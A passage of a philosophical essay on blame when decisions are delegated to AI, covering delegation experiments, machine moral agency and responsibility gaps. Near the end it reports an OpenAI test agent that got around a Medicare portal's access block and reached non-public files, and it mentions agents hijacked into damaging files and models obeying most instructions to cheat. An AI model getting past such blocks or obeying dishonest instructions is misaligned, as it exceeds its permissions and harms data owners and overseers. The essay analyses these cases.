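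Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of responsibility. If the unfair division happens, each player's responsibility is her share of the total increase in its probability, starting from the probability implied by how people usually play. In the main version, 17 per cent of first players chose unfairly, 56 per cent delegated and 40 per cent of their delegates chose unfairly, so the initial probability was 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40, or about 0.39. Delegating raised it to 0.40, and the delegate's unfair choice raised it to 1. If receivers expected these rates, a first player who delegated was responsible for only about 0.01 of the total increase of 0.61, or less than 2 per cent.

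This measure predicts punishment better than rival theories based only on the outcome or on the players' intentions, but it would be a poor measure of what people deserve. It compares the first player with the average player. If most first players were greedy, one who delegated would lower the probability of an unfair result and so, by this measure, bear no responsibility. But other people's greed doesn't excuse her, because she could have guaranteed a fair division, and delegating instead raised the risk to the receivers from zero to 40 per cent.

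### Using AI to ease one's conscience

People may also delegate to feel better about themselves. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman had participants divide $10 between themselves and a recipient. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for payment. About 35 per cent did so, although it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave significantly less than the others. A control version replaced ChatGPT with a program that did not seem to be an agent.

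Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, but those who did were probably not greedier from the start, because people with generous inclinations were more likely to involve it. So were people who thought that ChatGPT bore more of the responsibility. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that the AI made it morally easier to be selfish. If so, it reduced only people's feeling of responsibility. Someone who decides to keep nine of the ten dollars deserves just as much criticism when a chatbot passes on the code.

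In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied outright cheating. Their 597 American participants each saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so reporting a two as a six earned four extra cents. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

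| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Program following rules | Specified what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Program trained on examples | Picked an honest, partly dishonest or wholly dishonest set of reports | About 50% |
| Program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

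A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were very similar. The 15 per cent figure is close to the 14 per cent or so expected from random choice, since only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest participants, so the drop in honesty isn't just a result of how they classified the settings.

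The dial and the sets of examples let people cheat without spelling out a lie. That reduces the blame they deserve only if they failed to foresee what the program would do. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group to predict the behavior of a program trained on each set of examples, the most common answers were accurate. Someone who turns the dial to maximum profit is in much the same position as an agency that tells its doctors to cut the number of recipients by a fifth and doesn't ask how. But vagueness can't explain the whole effect, because participants who wrote rules had to specify every false report and still cheated more than people who reported for themselves.

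In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human delegate and a language model. They were no more likely to ask the model to cheat than to ask the person. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, they asked the model to cheat slightly more, intending it to declare 83 per cent of their income on average, compared with 85 per cent for a human delegate.

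Human delegates obeyed about 40 per cent of instructions to cheat fully on the die rolls, although they earned money for obeying, while the language models obeyed about 95 per cent. In the tax game, people obeyed about 25 per cent and the models about 60 per cent. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each instruction made the models much more honest. Companies have since released newer models, so these rates may no longer hold. Still, replacing people with software can remove some protection against bad instructions, because a human delegate may refuse them. A principal who switches to software because it never refuses is responsible for removing that protection.

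People can also get the result they want by choosing the right delegate. Köbis and colleagues showed participants the past reports of several possible delegates. The participants preferred dishonest delegates, and they were more willing to choose a wholly dishonest machine than a wholly dishonest person. Because they had seen the reports, they could not claim that the cheating surprised them.

### Blame in AI-assisted bail decisions

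*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021), which predates the release of ChatGPT, examined whether people blame software as they would blame a person. The researchers ran two online surveys of American residents, with 200 and 194 usable responses. Each respondent read eight short descriptions based on real defendants in Florida, four involving a human and four involving an AI program. In one survey, the human or program advised a judge, who always followed the advice. In the other, the human or program decided on bail alone. Respondents rated how much they agreed with statements about eight kinds of responsibility.

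Participants gave humans and programs similar ratings for blame, for causing the outcome, and for owing compensation. They considered humans more responsible for the task itself, such as overseeing it and having the skills to do it. For both humans and programs, they agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify its decisions.

Respondents gave both low ratings for blame, so the finding of equal blame doesn't mean that they strongly blamed the software. Whether software can deserve any blame is a separate question. More importantly for delegation, the first survey asked about the adviser and not about the judge who took the advice, so it doesn't show whether people blame a judge less for following a program than for deciding alone. Respondents may, without inconsistency, have blamed the software in addition to the judge.

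### What the experiments can tell us about governments

Bartling and Fischbacher's game removes most of the good reasons for delegating. The second player has no expertise, the first player saves no effort, and everyone can see who decided what. Receivers are still lenient, which is good evidence that people will let a delegator off lightly even when they know exactly what she did.

We can't infer from the game how much blame a government would escape by delegating. The students played for at most 27 francs in an hour, against strangers they would never knowingly meet again. A government that delegates decisions about benefits may have good reasons for doing so, and the delegate usually accepts the job voluntarily. Receivers could also aim their punishment precisely, whereas a voter has to judge everything a government has done over several years with a single vote. Outside the laboratory,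 blame might be easier to shift because the public often doesn't know who made a decision, or harder because opposition parties and journalists have strong reasons to trace a scandal back to a minister.

Another difference is that one person decides whether to delegate in each of these games, while a legislature decides by vote. Studies in which a group decides together to delegate are hard to find. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) comes closest. In that study's game, members of a group risk losing their money unless they jointly contribute enough to a common fund. Groups cooperated more when their members let artificial agents play for them, perhaps because the agents kept contributing when a person might have been tempted to stop. This suggests that delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. But each member delegated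 only her own moves, and nobody outside the group had to decide whom to blame.

Political scientists have long suspected governments of delegating to avoid blame. Morris Fiorina argued in 1982 that legislators who give an agency a broad mandate can avoid responsibility for its decisions, or at least disguise it. Roland Vaubel made a similar claim in 1986 about governments that let the International Monetary Fund impose unpopular conditions on them. The games make both claims more plausible because they show that the tactic can work between individuals.

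A more direct test would have a committee vote on whether to delegate an unfair choice, then let the people who lost out punish the committee, its individual members or the delegate. Those who lost out might shift less of the blame to the delegate than Bartling and Fischbacher's receivers did, because they would be used to the idea that several people can be at fault for one decision, or they might shift more, because punishing the whole committee would hurt members who had voted against delegating.

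## Whether a machine can be morally responsible

A doctor who wrongly refuses a disability claim can deserve blame, whether or not the agency that hired her does too. If software wrongly refuses the claim, it can share the blame only if software can deserve blame at all. Few people think a spreadsheet can. But many philosophers think companies and states can, though they aren't human beings, so the fact that software isn't human doesn't settle whether it can deserve blame.

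### The parity argument

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argues that criminal law accepted corporations as offenders long ago and can't reasonably refuse to do the same with AI systems, which simulate human attributes much better. *Corporate Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes him among several writers who reason from companies to machines. His version concerns what the law may do, and the law sometimes imposes penalties on people who deserve no blame. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, makes the comparison for moral responsibility. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

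1. Some organised groups are morally responsible for what they do, because they have certain functional capacities. They can judge their options as right or wrong, obtain the information they need to do so, and act on the result.
2. A machine could have the same capacities.
3. Therefore, a machine could be morally responsible.

The capacities in step 1 are close to Pettit's three conditions, and List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, defends the step for groups that meet them. His case for step 2 begins by defining an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that work as goals, and the ability to act on both. Brains, circuits and committees could all provide these. List suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

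Moral agency also requires the ability to make moral judgments and respond to them. List describes two ways to give a machine this ability. Engineers could program moral rules into it, which makes its behaviour easier to check in advance, but moral rules are very hard to write down completely. They could also train it on thousands of examples of good decisions, which may come closer to human judgment but is harder to verify.

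List doesn't claim that any existing machine qualifies. He also doesn't conclude that a machine is responsible just because people want someone to blame.

### Rejecting the first step

One can reject step 1 by denying that groups are ever responsible. If Narveson is right that only individuals can be responsible, companies offer no precedent for machines. Hakli and Mäkelä apply their doubts about autonomy to both groups and robots, since both get their aims from someone else. This position is consistent, but it removes only one reason for thinking that machines could be responsible. Someone who believes they could be for other reasons can agree that companies are never responsible.

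Collins accepts that groups are responsible but denies that functional capacities are enough to make them so. She says that a company can be aware of its own wrongdoing only through its members. A machine has no members, so it can't be aware of wrongdoing in this way.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also thinks that members make the difference, but his argument is about free choice rather than consciousness. He grants that a machine can rank its options, store something like beliefs and desires, and learn from examples what counts as harm, but he doubts whether its choices are free.

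Courtenage distinguishes between limiting someone's options and controlling how she chooses among them. Limited options alone don't excuse her, as Frankfurt's example of Jones suggested. But if someone tampers with her mind so that she can't conceive of acting differently, she is not responsible. The philosopher Robert Kane uses the term "covert nonconstraining control" for cases where a manipulator gives people the desires that lead them to do what he wants.

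For Courtenage, designing a machine has the same effect. The makers of a program that picks staff for promotion have to decide what it will aim at and how it will judge candidates, because otherwise they could not be confident that it would do the job. A company's founders also give it a purpose and a structure, but its will depends partly on the wills of its members, which the founders did not design. For example, a board can adopt an environmental policy because its members have come to care about rivers. A machine's users and engineers can change it too, but they are not parts of it, so their freedom doesn't become the machine's.

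Courtenage considers two ways a machine might act independently of its design. It might choose at random, but its design would still make it follow the random result, whereas a person who rolls a die has decided to rely on it. It might rewrite its own code, but it would judge the changes by the standards its designers gave it. He takes more seriously the possibility of a robot that has only the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, and has to learn how from happy people. Courtenage concedes that such a weak design might leave enough freedom for responsibility, though he can't say where the threshold lies.

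It is hard to say which side of that threshold a language model falls on. Its developers don't write out its values one by one, and much of its behaviour comes from the enormous amount of human writing they train it on. But they then train it further to behave as they want.

The comparison with manipulation has a weakness that also applies to machines other than language models. Brainwashing excuses Mele's Beth because it overrode values she already had, but a new machine has none to override. Suppose a couple chose an embryo's genes so that their child would be kind, then raised her to be a nurse. We would still give her credit for her kindness if she could question her upbringing and had come to stand by it. This suggests that an agent's ability to reconsider its aims matters more than who originally chose them.

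Dan-Cohen's corporation, in which computers have replaced all the people, shows why step 1 matters. If responsibility depends only on functional capacities, the corporation stays responsible as long as it makes decisions in the same way. On Courtenage's view, it stops being responsible when the last human member leaves, even if none of its decisions change. This may seem strange, but Courtenage could answer that the human members were the corporation's only source of aims that nobody designed.

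### Whether machines could have the capacities

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models and similar systems lack what responsibility requires. In Keshet's view, a responsible agent can take its acts as its own and stand behind them or disown them, and to do this it needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C has malfunctioned but isn't mistaken, because only the people reading it take the number to be about the temperature.

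A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, then selects one, often partly at random. Keshet argues that this is not a choice, just as a thermometer's reading is not a belief. He extends the point to reasoning models, which may write out several lines of argument and select the most common or most consistent answer, but which in his view do not recognise any of the arguments as reasons. He concludes that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

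Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice. But a description of how a model picks words doesn't by itself show that the model has no reasons, just as a description of brain cells firing doesn't show that a person has none. His argument depends on the claim that a model's internal states mean nothing to the model, which philosophers dispute. The same argument could also count against holding companies responsible, because a company's minutes mean something only to the people who read them. Keshet could reply that some of those people are members of the company, but this would bring him close to Courtenage's position. He discusses only systems that generate text by predicting what comes next, so he leaves open whether other kinds of machine could be responsible.

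Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, accepts step 1 and leaves step 2 open. She counts most states as moral agents because they can deliberate, review their own reasons and revise their policies. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, she points out that we regard adults as moral agents despite their limited rationality and understanding, so the standard can't be very high. But Erskine thinks present machines fall short of it and are only tools of the people and states that use them.

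Erskine illustrates this with the Phalanx, a naval weapon that can find, track and fire on targets by itself. It is autonomous in the weak sense that nobody has to press a button. A moral agent needs what she calls reflexive autonomy, the ability to examine the plans and preferences it started with and change them for reasons of its own. Until a machine can do that, its plans are those of its engineers and operators.

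A current language model can criticise its own plan and write a better one, which looks like a step toward reflexive autonomy. But to be reflexively autonomous, it would also need to be able to change its aims. If an agency tells a model to reduce benefit payments, the model may find a clearer way to word the agency's letters. Reflexive autonomy would require it to be able to conclude that the aim was unjust, and to act on that conclusion without being programmed or told to.

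### What artificial moral agency requires

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Semler (2025) also accepts that machines could be moral agents but denies that any are. Semler imagines an alien called TJ who speaks English and mixes easily with people. To find out whether TJ is a moral agent, we would need to know what TJ can do. If we discovered that TJ's brain was made of gummy worms, we would still have to work out whether that mattered. Semler warns against assuming that moral agency requires everything that accompanies it in humans, such as moral emotion.

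Semler holds that a moral agent must be capable of intentional action, which requires mental states, and must respond to moral reasons and have some moral understanding. It need not be conscious. She distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from those that can also be responsible for them, so an agent might wrong a claimant without being to blame. She finds that existing language models are not even the first kind of agent, because they lack mental states and show only minimal moral competence.

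### Responsibility as a role

Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2025), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, are more willing to call machines responsible. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating responsibility as a role that society assigns to encourage good behaviour. In their view, a machine that takes over a task shares responsibility for the outcome with its designers and users.

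They present a practical proposal by Basti and Vitiello for such a machine. Engineers first build ethical constraints into its training. A program that trades in financial markets, for example, would seek profit only within limits on where the money comes from and where it goes. The machine must then be able to assess its decisions ethically before acting on them. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues think safeguards like these need to be built in because machines can act too fast for people to supervise each decision.

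This is a sensible way to design a trading program, but it doesn't show that the program could deserve blame. A smoke alarm's role is to warn people about fires, but we don't blame it when its battery runs out. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues largely accept this, saying that the responsibility given to AI should not focus on blame and that ultimate responsibility remains with humans. They assign machines something closer to forward-looking responsibility, so their view doesn't establish the parity argument's conclusion about moral responsibility.

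Semler argues against basing moral agency on how people treat a machine. Someone may grow attached to a voice on the telephone and believe that it belongs to someone who matters morally. If she learns that the voice is automated, she will change her mind, because her attitude depended on a belief about what was at the other end of the line.

### Four requirements for language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a language model to carry out tasks with other software. It might read a claimant's file, compare it with the rules and send a letter refusing the claim. Whether such an agent could deserve blame for a wrongful refusal depends on which capacities blame requires.

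The first candidate is responsiveness to moral reasons. Models' fluent discussion of moral reasons is weak evidence that they respond to them, because models have learned from texts in which people discuss such reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models' failures count against attributing robust moral competence to them, even when their answers look appropriate. Keshet cites a 2025 paper by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice could change with the wording of the question. If the rewording doesn't change the moral facts, a model that changes its answer is responding to something other than those facts.

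The models that Köbis and colleagues studied obeyed most requests to cheat but became much more honest when the instructions banned misreporting. They seem to have been responding more to instructions than to the reasons against cheating. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes contemporary agents as severely lacking in the capacity for moral decisions, but the works it cites for this date from 2020 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about newer models. Current agents probably do not meet this requirement, but better training might change that.

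Blame also seems to require fairly stable aims, because without them an act doesn't come from a settled will. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports case studies in which people could get language-model agents to act directly against their owners' interests. The agents damaged files, used up computing resources in endless loops and turned minor errors into serious failures. A caseworker who is misled by a forged letter still wants to apply the rules correctly, but if a stranger's message can give an agent a new goal, the agent is more like a person under hypnosis.

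It is also unclear whether the stable aims should belong to a single running copy of a model, the model itself or the whole system. An agency could run a thousand copies of one model, each working on a different claim with no memory of the others, then replace them all in an update. A claimant who wanted to blame "the machine" might mean any of the three. A public agency also changes its staff, but its records and policies let later staff recognise its past decisions as the agency's own. Engineers could give a software system similar records, so this obstacle may be temporary.

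Philosophers disagree about whether a machine must be conscious, or able to suffer, to be morally responsible. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes one camp that thinks a machine with a sufficiently complex organisation could be a moral agent, and another that denies that current systems are moral agents, partly because they lack consciousness. Carissa Véliz, in the second camp, calls algorithms "moral zombies" and argues that without experience they can't understand what makes harm bad.

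Courtenage replies that consciousness isn't sufficient for responsibility, since small children are conscious but not responsible, and isn't necessary, since we blame companies, which aren't conscious. The first point is correct but doesn't bear on whether consciousness is necessary. The second works only if we are right to blame companies, which Véliz can deny, and if the members' consciousness plays no part in making a company blameworthy, which Collins can deny.

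There is no agreed test for whether a language model is conscious, and people's reactions are a poor guide. Erskine recounts the trial of a many-legged robot designed to clear landmines by stepping on them. It lost its legs one by one and kept dragging itself forward until the colonel in charge stopped the test as inhumane, although nobody had shown that the robot could feel anything. If blame requires consciousness, there is currently no good reason to think that language-model agents meet that requirement.

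The last possible condition for moral responsibility is that the agent can be sanctioned. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that we can't hold a military robot responsible because we can't punish it. Courtenage answers that people punish companies, which don't experience punishment either. But a fine takes away money that a company is trying to keep, and its board can change policy to avoid another. An agency can switch off or retrain a language model, but this is like repairing a machine unless the model can recognize it as a response to what it did and change for that reason.

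A machine could have money of its own. In 2017 a European Parliament report suggested exploring a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. This could help a claimant recover her losses, but it would establish only legal liability, not moral responsibility. A bridge could also have a compensation fund without being at fault if it collapsed.

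### Appointing a machine and appointing an official

Suppose engineers overcame all these obstacles and a legislature could choose either a human commissioner or a morally responsible machine to decide benefit claims. A commissioner's guilt would not reduce the legislature's own blame, and there is no reason to treat a machine's guilt differently.

Suppose two agencies buy systems with identical test results and supervise them equally well. Only one of the systems is a moral agent, but neither agency can tell whether its own is. If both systems make the same mistake, the one that is a moral agent may be to blame for it, but the two agencies are equally to blame, just as an agency's blame did not depend on how guilty its doctor was.

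List compares the people who make an AI system with parents, who normally aren't responsible for what their adult children do. The comparison is reasonable for a designer whose system has long acted independently. It doesn't fit a legislature that delegates power to a machine, because parents don't appoint their adult children to exercise power on their behalf. List himself says that people can be responsible for a machine's acts because they authorised its use. He also wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if the systems, or legal representatives who take on full responsibility for them, are fit to be held responsible for what happens. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring moral machines is too onerous, and that handing liability to representatives can't be justified in the way it is for groups.

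*Intelligent AI Delegation* includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability in its definition of delegation. That definition makes sense if it means the delegate takes on new duties, but not if it means the legislature loses its own.

A delegate's moral abilities do affect what the legislature has to do. A conscientious commissioner may notice that a rule is cutting off people it was meant to protect, and refuse to apply it until someone corrects it. The legislature can reasonably leave such cases to her. If it appoints a machine that can't recognise them, it has to foresee more of them itself or have someone else watch for them. The legislature is therefore responsible for more when it uses today's systems.

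Semler goes further and argues that delegating moral decisions to current AI is wrong even when the results are accurate, because a decision that ought to be someone's moral action becomes a mere behaviour of the system. This is plausible for deciding whether a family should lose its only income, though less so for adding up payments. But the legislature still acts when it decides to use the system, and it can be blamed for that decision.

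In practice, the blame may fall on someone with less power than the legislature. *Hiding Behind Machines* warns that people may scapegoat human operators when technology fails, even though the operators have less and less control. A caseworker whose only job is to approve the machine's letters could be in this position. The legislature can avoid this by giving her the time and authority to overrule the machine, or by not listing her as the decision-maker.

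## Harms for which no one seems responsible

If software can't deserve blame, and everyone who built, bought or used it has a good excuse, there may be nobody to blame for a serious harm. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when blame seems called for but no one meets the conditions for it. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of an accident caused by a person who is now dead. That is a different problem, because that person may well have been to blame but can no longer be held to account. In a responsibility gap, even a perfect investigation would find no one to blame.

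### How the gap is supposed to arise

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines undermine the traditional rule that whoever makes or operates a machine is responsible for what it does. The rule is fair as long as these people can predict the machine's behaviour. People write every instruction in a conventional program, and a programmer can in principle read the code to see what it will do. A neural network's behaviour depends on many numbers that training adjusts and nobody chose. Some systems also keep learning in use by trial and error, so their mistakes are part of how they work, not a sign of careless engineering. Matthias concludes that the maker and operator can't be morally responsible or liable for what such a machine does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* states his point as a matter of degree: the less people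 can control a technology or intervene in it, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He imagines one that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners is expensive, but they don't justify the killing.

The programmers built the weapon to make its own choices. Sparrow thinks they are not responsible for its bad choices if they warned the army that it might make them. The commander sent the weapon on its mission but did not pick the target, so Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame her for that choice. The weapon can't be responsible because nobody can punish it.

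Each step relies on a different condition for blame. The makers claim they could not foresee the act, and the commander claims to have lacked control over it. The machine is exempt from blame, like a small child. There is a gap only if all three points are true, so a critic can accept that machines are exempt and still deny the gap by showing that one of the people involved had enough knowledge and control.

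Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to stop using learning machines, so society has to face the gap in responsibility. Sparrow instead concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because an army fights justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths.

That requirement seems too strict if it means that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death. A bomb with a hidden defect may fall on a house even though the factory, the ground crew and the pilot all did their jobs well. Few people would conclude that the army should never have used bombs. A more plausible requirement is answerability, meaning that someone can explain why the army used the weapon and what it did to protect civilians. A state can meet this requirement even if nobody deserves blame.

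### Choosing to use an unpredictable machine

A farmer who keeps an aggressive bull beside a public footpath can't predict which walker it will charge. She is still to blame if it hurts someone, because she could foresee that kind of harm and could have used another field. Similarly, the maker of a neural network may know that it will make mistakes without being able to predict which ones. If blame requires only that people foresee the kind of harm, Matthias's argument from unpredictability fails in many cases.

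Peter Königs (2022) argues that believers in responsibility gaps have not explained clearly when these gaps occur or why we should worry about them. Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates a gap. He thinks responsibility is a flexible practice with several parts, including asking for reasons and correcting behaviour, and that people can adapt it to machines. His view is persuasive for answerability, but retraining a program does not show that anyone deserved blame. Huzeyfe Demirtas (2025) agrees with Matthias that responsibility gaps exist, but argues that current AI raises no concern about responsibility that older technologies did not, and that the gaps are no reason to avoid using it.

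Sparrow anticipated the reply that using the weapon is itself a blameworthy choice. Officers who fire long-range artillery know that some shells will miss, and they are responsible for that risk. He doubts that this reasoning still applies when the weapon really chooses its own targets. But a commander who sends out a weapon she knows to be unreliable has no better excuse than an agency that knowingly hires a careless doctor.

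On this reply, however, people are guilty only of taking a risk, not of what the machine then did. A human pilot who knowingly bombed surrendering soldiers would be a murderer, but the commander who launched the autonomous weapon was at most reckless, so there may be much less blame to assign than the killing seems to call for. In 2016, John Danaher described a related "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a terrible act but nobody is a suitable target. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats this lack of anyone to punish as a distinct objection to military robots. The desire to punish is a poor guide, though, since it can lead people to blame a commander for murder when she is guilty of something else.

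In other cases the risk is reasonable to take. Suppose human assessors wrongly refuse 8 in every 100 disability claims, and well-tested software wrongly refuses 3. An agency that switches to the software, watches for errors and corrects them quickly has done nothing wrong. It should still pay the claimants it wrongly refused and apologize for the trouble, but it isn't clear that anyone deserves blame. If no one does, the errors are bad luck and there is no responsibility gap.

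Keshet's argument that language models don't make choices doesn't by itself show that any person is responsible for a harm. Even if the machine is not to blame, each person involved may still have an excuse.

### How much control commanders and designers have

Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders have more control than Sparrow allows. A commander can control whether a harm occurs without choosing the victim, because the harm won't occur unless she orders the weapon launched.

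People aren't to blame for a harm just because it depended on their choice. Parents could have prevented their adult son's crimes by never having children, yet they aren't to blame for them. The commander differs because she sends the weapon to do a dangerous job and has evidence about what it might do. She has a great deal of control over a weapon that attacks within a minute and that she can call back. But if it patrols alone for three weeks and she can't reach it, nearly all her control lies in the decision to launch, so she needs much better evidence before making it.

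Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that there are responsibility gaps. They think that when an autonomous machine causes harm, either no one is to blame or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. In their view, the real danger is a "control gap", in which the machine controls its own behaviour less well than it should and so exposes people to an unacceptable risk.

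This change of emphasis helps because engineers can look for a control gap before anyone is hurt. A benefits program that can't distinguish back payments from regular income has such a gap from the day it starts, whoever turns out to be at fault. But someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the manufacturer leaves that to the ministry, and the ministry assumes that a regulator has checked, the control gap can produce another problem of many hands, because it may be hard to say who is to blame for the missing standard.

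### Taking responsibility voluntarily

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything an army does. They propose a "blank check" in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do.

The proposal could make armies more careful, since a general who knows she will face punishment has a strong reason to reject a weapon she doesn't understand. But a signature can't make someone blameworthy. If a general signs for a weapon after every reasonable check and it fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, punishing her is like punishing a volunteer who offers to go to prison in a guilty man's place. Her promise may still justify making her resign or pay compensation.

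Maximilian Kiener (2022) rejects this version and proposes that people can voluntarily take on a duty to answer for a harm, even after it has happened, by saying that they will, much as they can create a permission by giving consent. Answerability can more plausibly be taken on this way than blame can. If a new minister says "I will answer for this" about software she inherited, claimants have someone to question without anyone having to claim that she launched it.

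Such a promise is worth little unless she can find out what went wrong and fix it. If the supplier won't let her see the test results, she can only repeat that she is sorry. If answering for harm were purely voluntary, ministers could leave no one answerable by keeping quiet. Public officials therefore need a duty to answer for harm before anything goes wrong, and a voluntary promise is mainly useful where no office already has that duty.

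### Whether some gaps are welcome

Danaher (2022) suggests that we should sometimes want a responsibility gap. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will do something terrible whichever patient she chooses, and the decision may trouble her for life. Danaher argues that people can escape some of this burden by delegating tragic choices to machines, if they accept that nobody is then fully responsible for those choices.

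If a hospital let a machine choose which patients to save, someone would still have to decide whether it should favour younger patients, favour those most likely to survive, or draw lots. The hospital can make that decision calmly and in public, months in advance, which is kinder to the doctor on duty. But the hospital is then answerable for the policy, so this mostly moves responsibility to people better able to bear it. No one would be responsible only if no one had chosen the policy or could defend it, and that would be a worse way to decide who lives.

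The argument is also easy to abuse. A government that lets software cut disability benefits could call the choice tragic because money is short, even though it could have raised taxes. Danaher limits his claim to dilemmas in which every option involves a serious moral loss, and few decisions about benefits are like that.

### When the responsible party is a group

Most philosophers who reply to Matthias and Sparrow look for an individual to hold responsible. Isaac Taylor (2021) argues that group agents can fill the responsibility gaps left by autonomous weapons, and he also considers the military-industrial complex, which consists of the armed forces and the firms that supply them. His approach is promising because several people together can have the knowledge and control that each of them lacks alone.

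Suppose a ministry of defence approves a new autonomous weapon. Its test team knows that the camera often fails to detect white cloth in low sunlight. Its planners know that the weapon will fly at dawn, and its lawyers know that enemy soldiers in the region surrender by waving white cloth. None of these officials can foresee that the weapon will attack surrendering soldiers, but anyone who knew all three facts could.

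The ministry has an approval procedure meant to bring such information together, and it could have delayed the weapon. It therefore had the understanding, the evidence and the control that Pettit requires, even if each official reasonably relied on the others. Blaming the ministry identifies a failure that no description of one person's conduct would capture. The individuals may also deserve some blame.

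Now suppose the test team works for a subcontractor abroad, the planners for the army and the lawyers for an allied government. They have never met, and no procedure connects them. "The supply network knew" would then mean only that each group knew something different. The network could not have considered the facts together or decided to delay the weapon, so blaming it would not fill the responsibility gap. It isn't a group agent by Collins's test, because its members have not committed themselves to any common way of deciding.

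But the network does contain organised groups. The army could have made its contractor hand over all test results, and its allies might have shared their legal advice if it had asked. If it did neither, it is to blame for not setting up a way to share this information. Held's three pedestrians had a similar duty to organise, although an army has years to do it and they had minutes. Taylor's proposal therefore works best for military suppliers that share a programme office or a standing safety board. Where suppliers share neither, it is more accurate to blame the body that should have created one.

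Some writers count people and machines together as the party that acts. F. Allan Hanson argued in 2009 for "extended agency", in which responsibility belongs to the combination of people and tools that carries out an action. Sven Nyholm (2018) sees many automated systems as collaborating with people under human supervision, and he assigns responsibility mainly to the humans who set the goals and can stop the machine. Nyholm's view is easier to accept, because causing something is not enough to make a combination fit for blame. If a tourist and a hired self-driving car cause a crash together, their combination ends when she returns the car, so it cannot later explain itself or reform.

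A benefits agency and its software make a better candidate for a responsible collective because they work together for years under one set of rules. But the combination lasts because of the agency. Only the agency can replace the other part, and it remains the same agency when it buys different software. So the software seems to be part of how the agency reaches decisions, like its forms and files, and we can blame the agency without counting the software as a member.

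Luciano Floridi (2016) assigns responsibility for a harm to everyone in the network whose combined actions caused it, regardless of what they knew or intended, so he doesn't need a group agent. This may encourage all of them to be careful. But a rule that ignores knowledge and intention assigns liability rather than blame, so it could compensate victims without showing that anyone is morally responsible for the harm.

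Even blaming an organised group doesn't account for all the blame that Sparrow's case seems to warrant. A ministry that ignores its own test reports is reckless, perhaps grossly so, but it has not decided to kill prisoners, so nobody is guilty of that decision if the machine can't be.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model and had asked it to research spending on medicines. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. After the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way around the restriction.

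Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and that ministers called the impact "relatively minor". The case is useful partly because there was no disaster to distort the search for a culprit. There was still a clear wrong, since the agent went where it had no permission to go.

News of the breach spread slowly. The dates below come mostly from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Services Australia is the agency that runs the portal.

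| Date in 2026 | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team |
| 11 September | Cybersecurity staff at Services Australia |
| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency |
| 17 September | Senior advisers to the minister for government services |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | The public |

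OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August, when it reviewed old test runs after other OpenAI agents had attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. So the company seems to have Matthias's excuse, because nobody there foresaw that this model would enter this portal. But the company knew that the model could reach other organisations' websites and lacked protections that its public products had. That seems enough to foresee some kind of unauthorised access. The Hugging Face attack came a month after the breach, though, so the danger was less obvious in June than it is now. How much blame the company deserves for the breach depends on what its earlier tests had shown.

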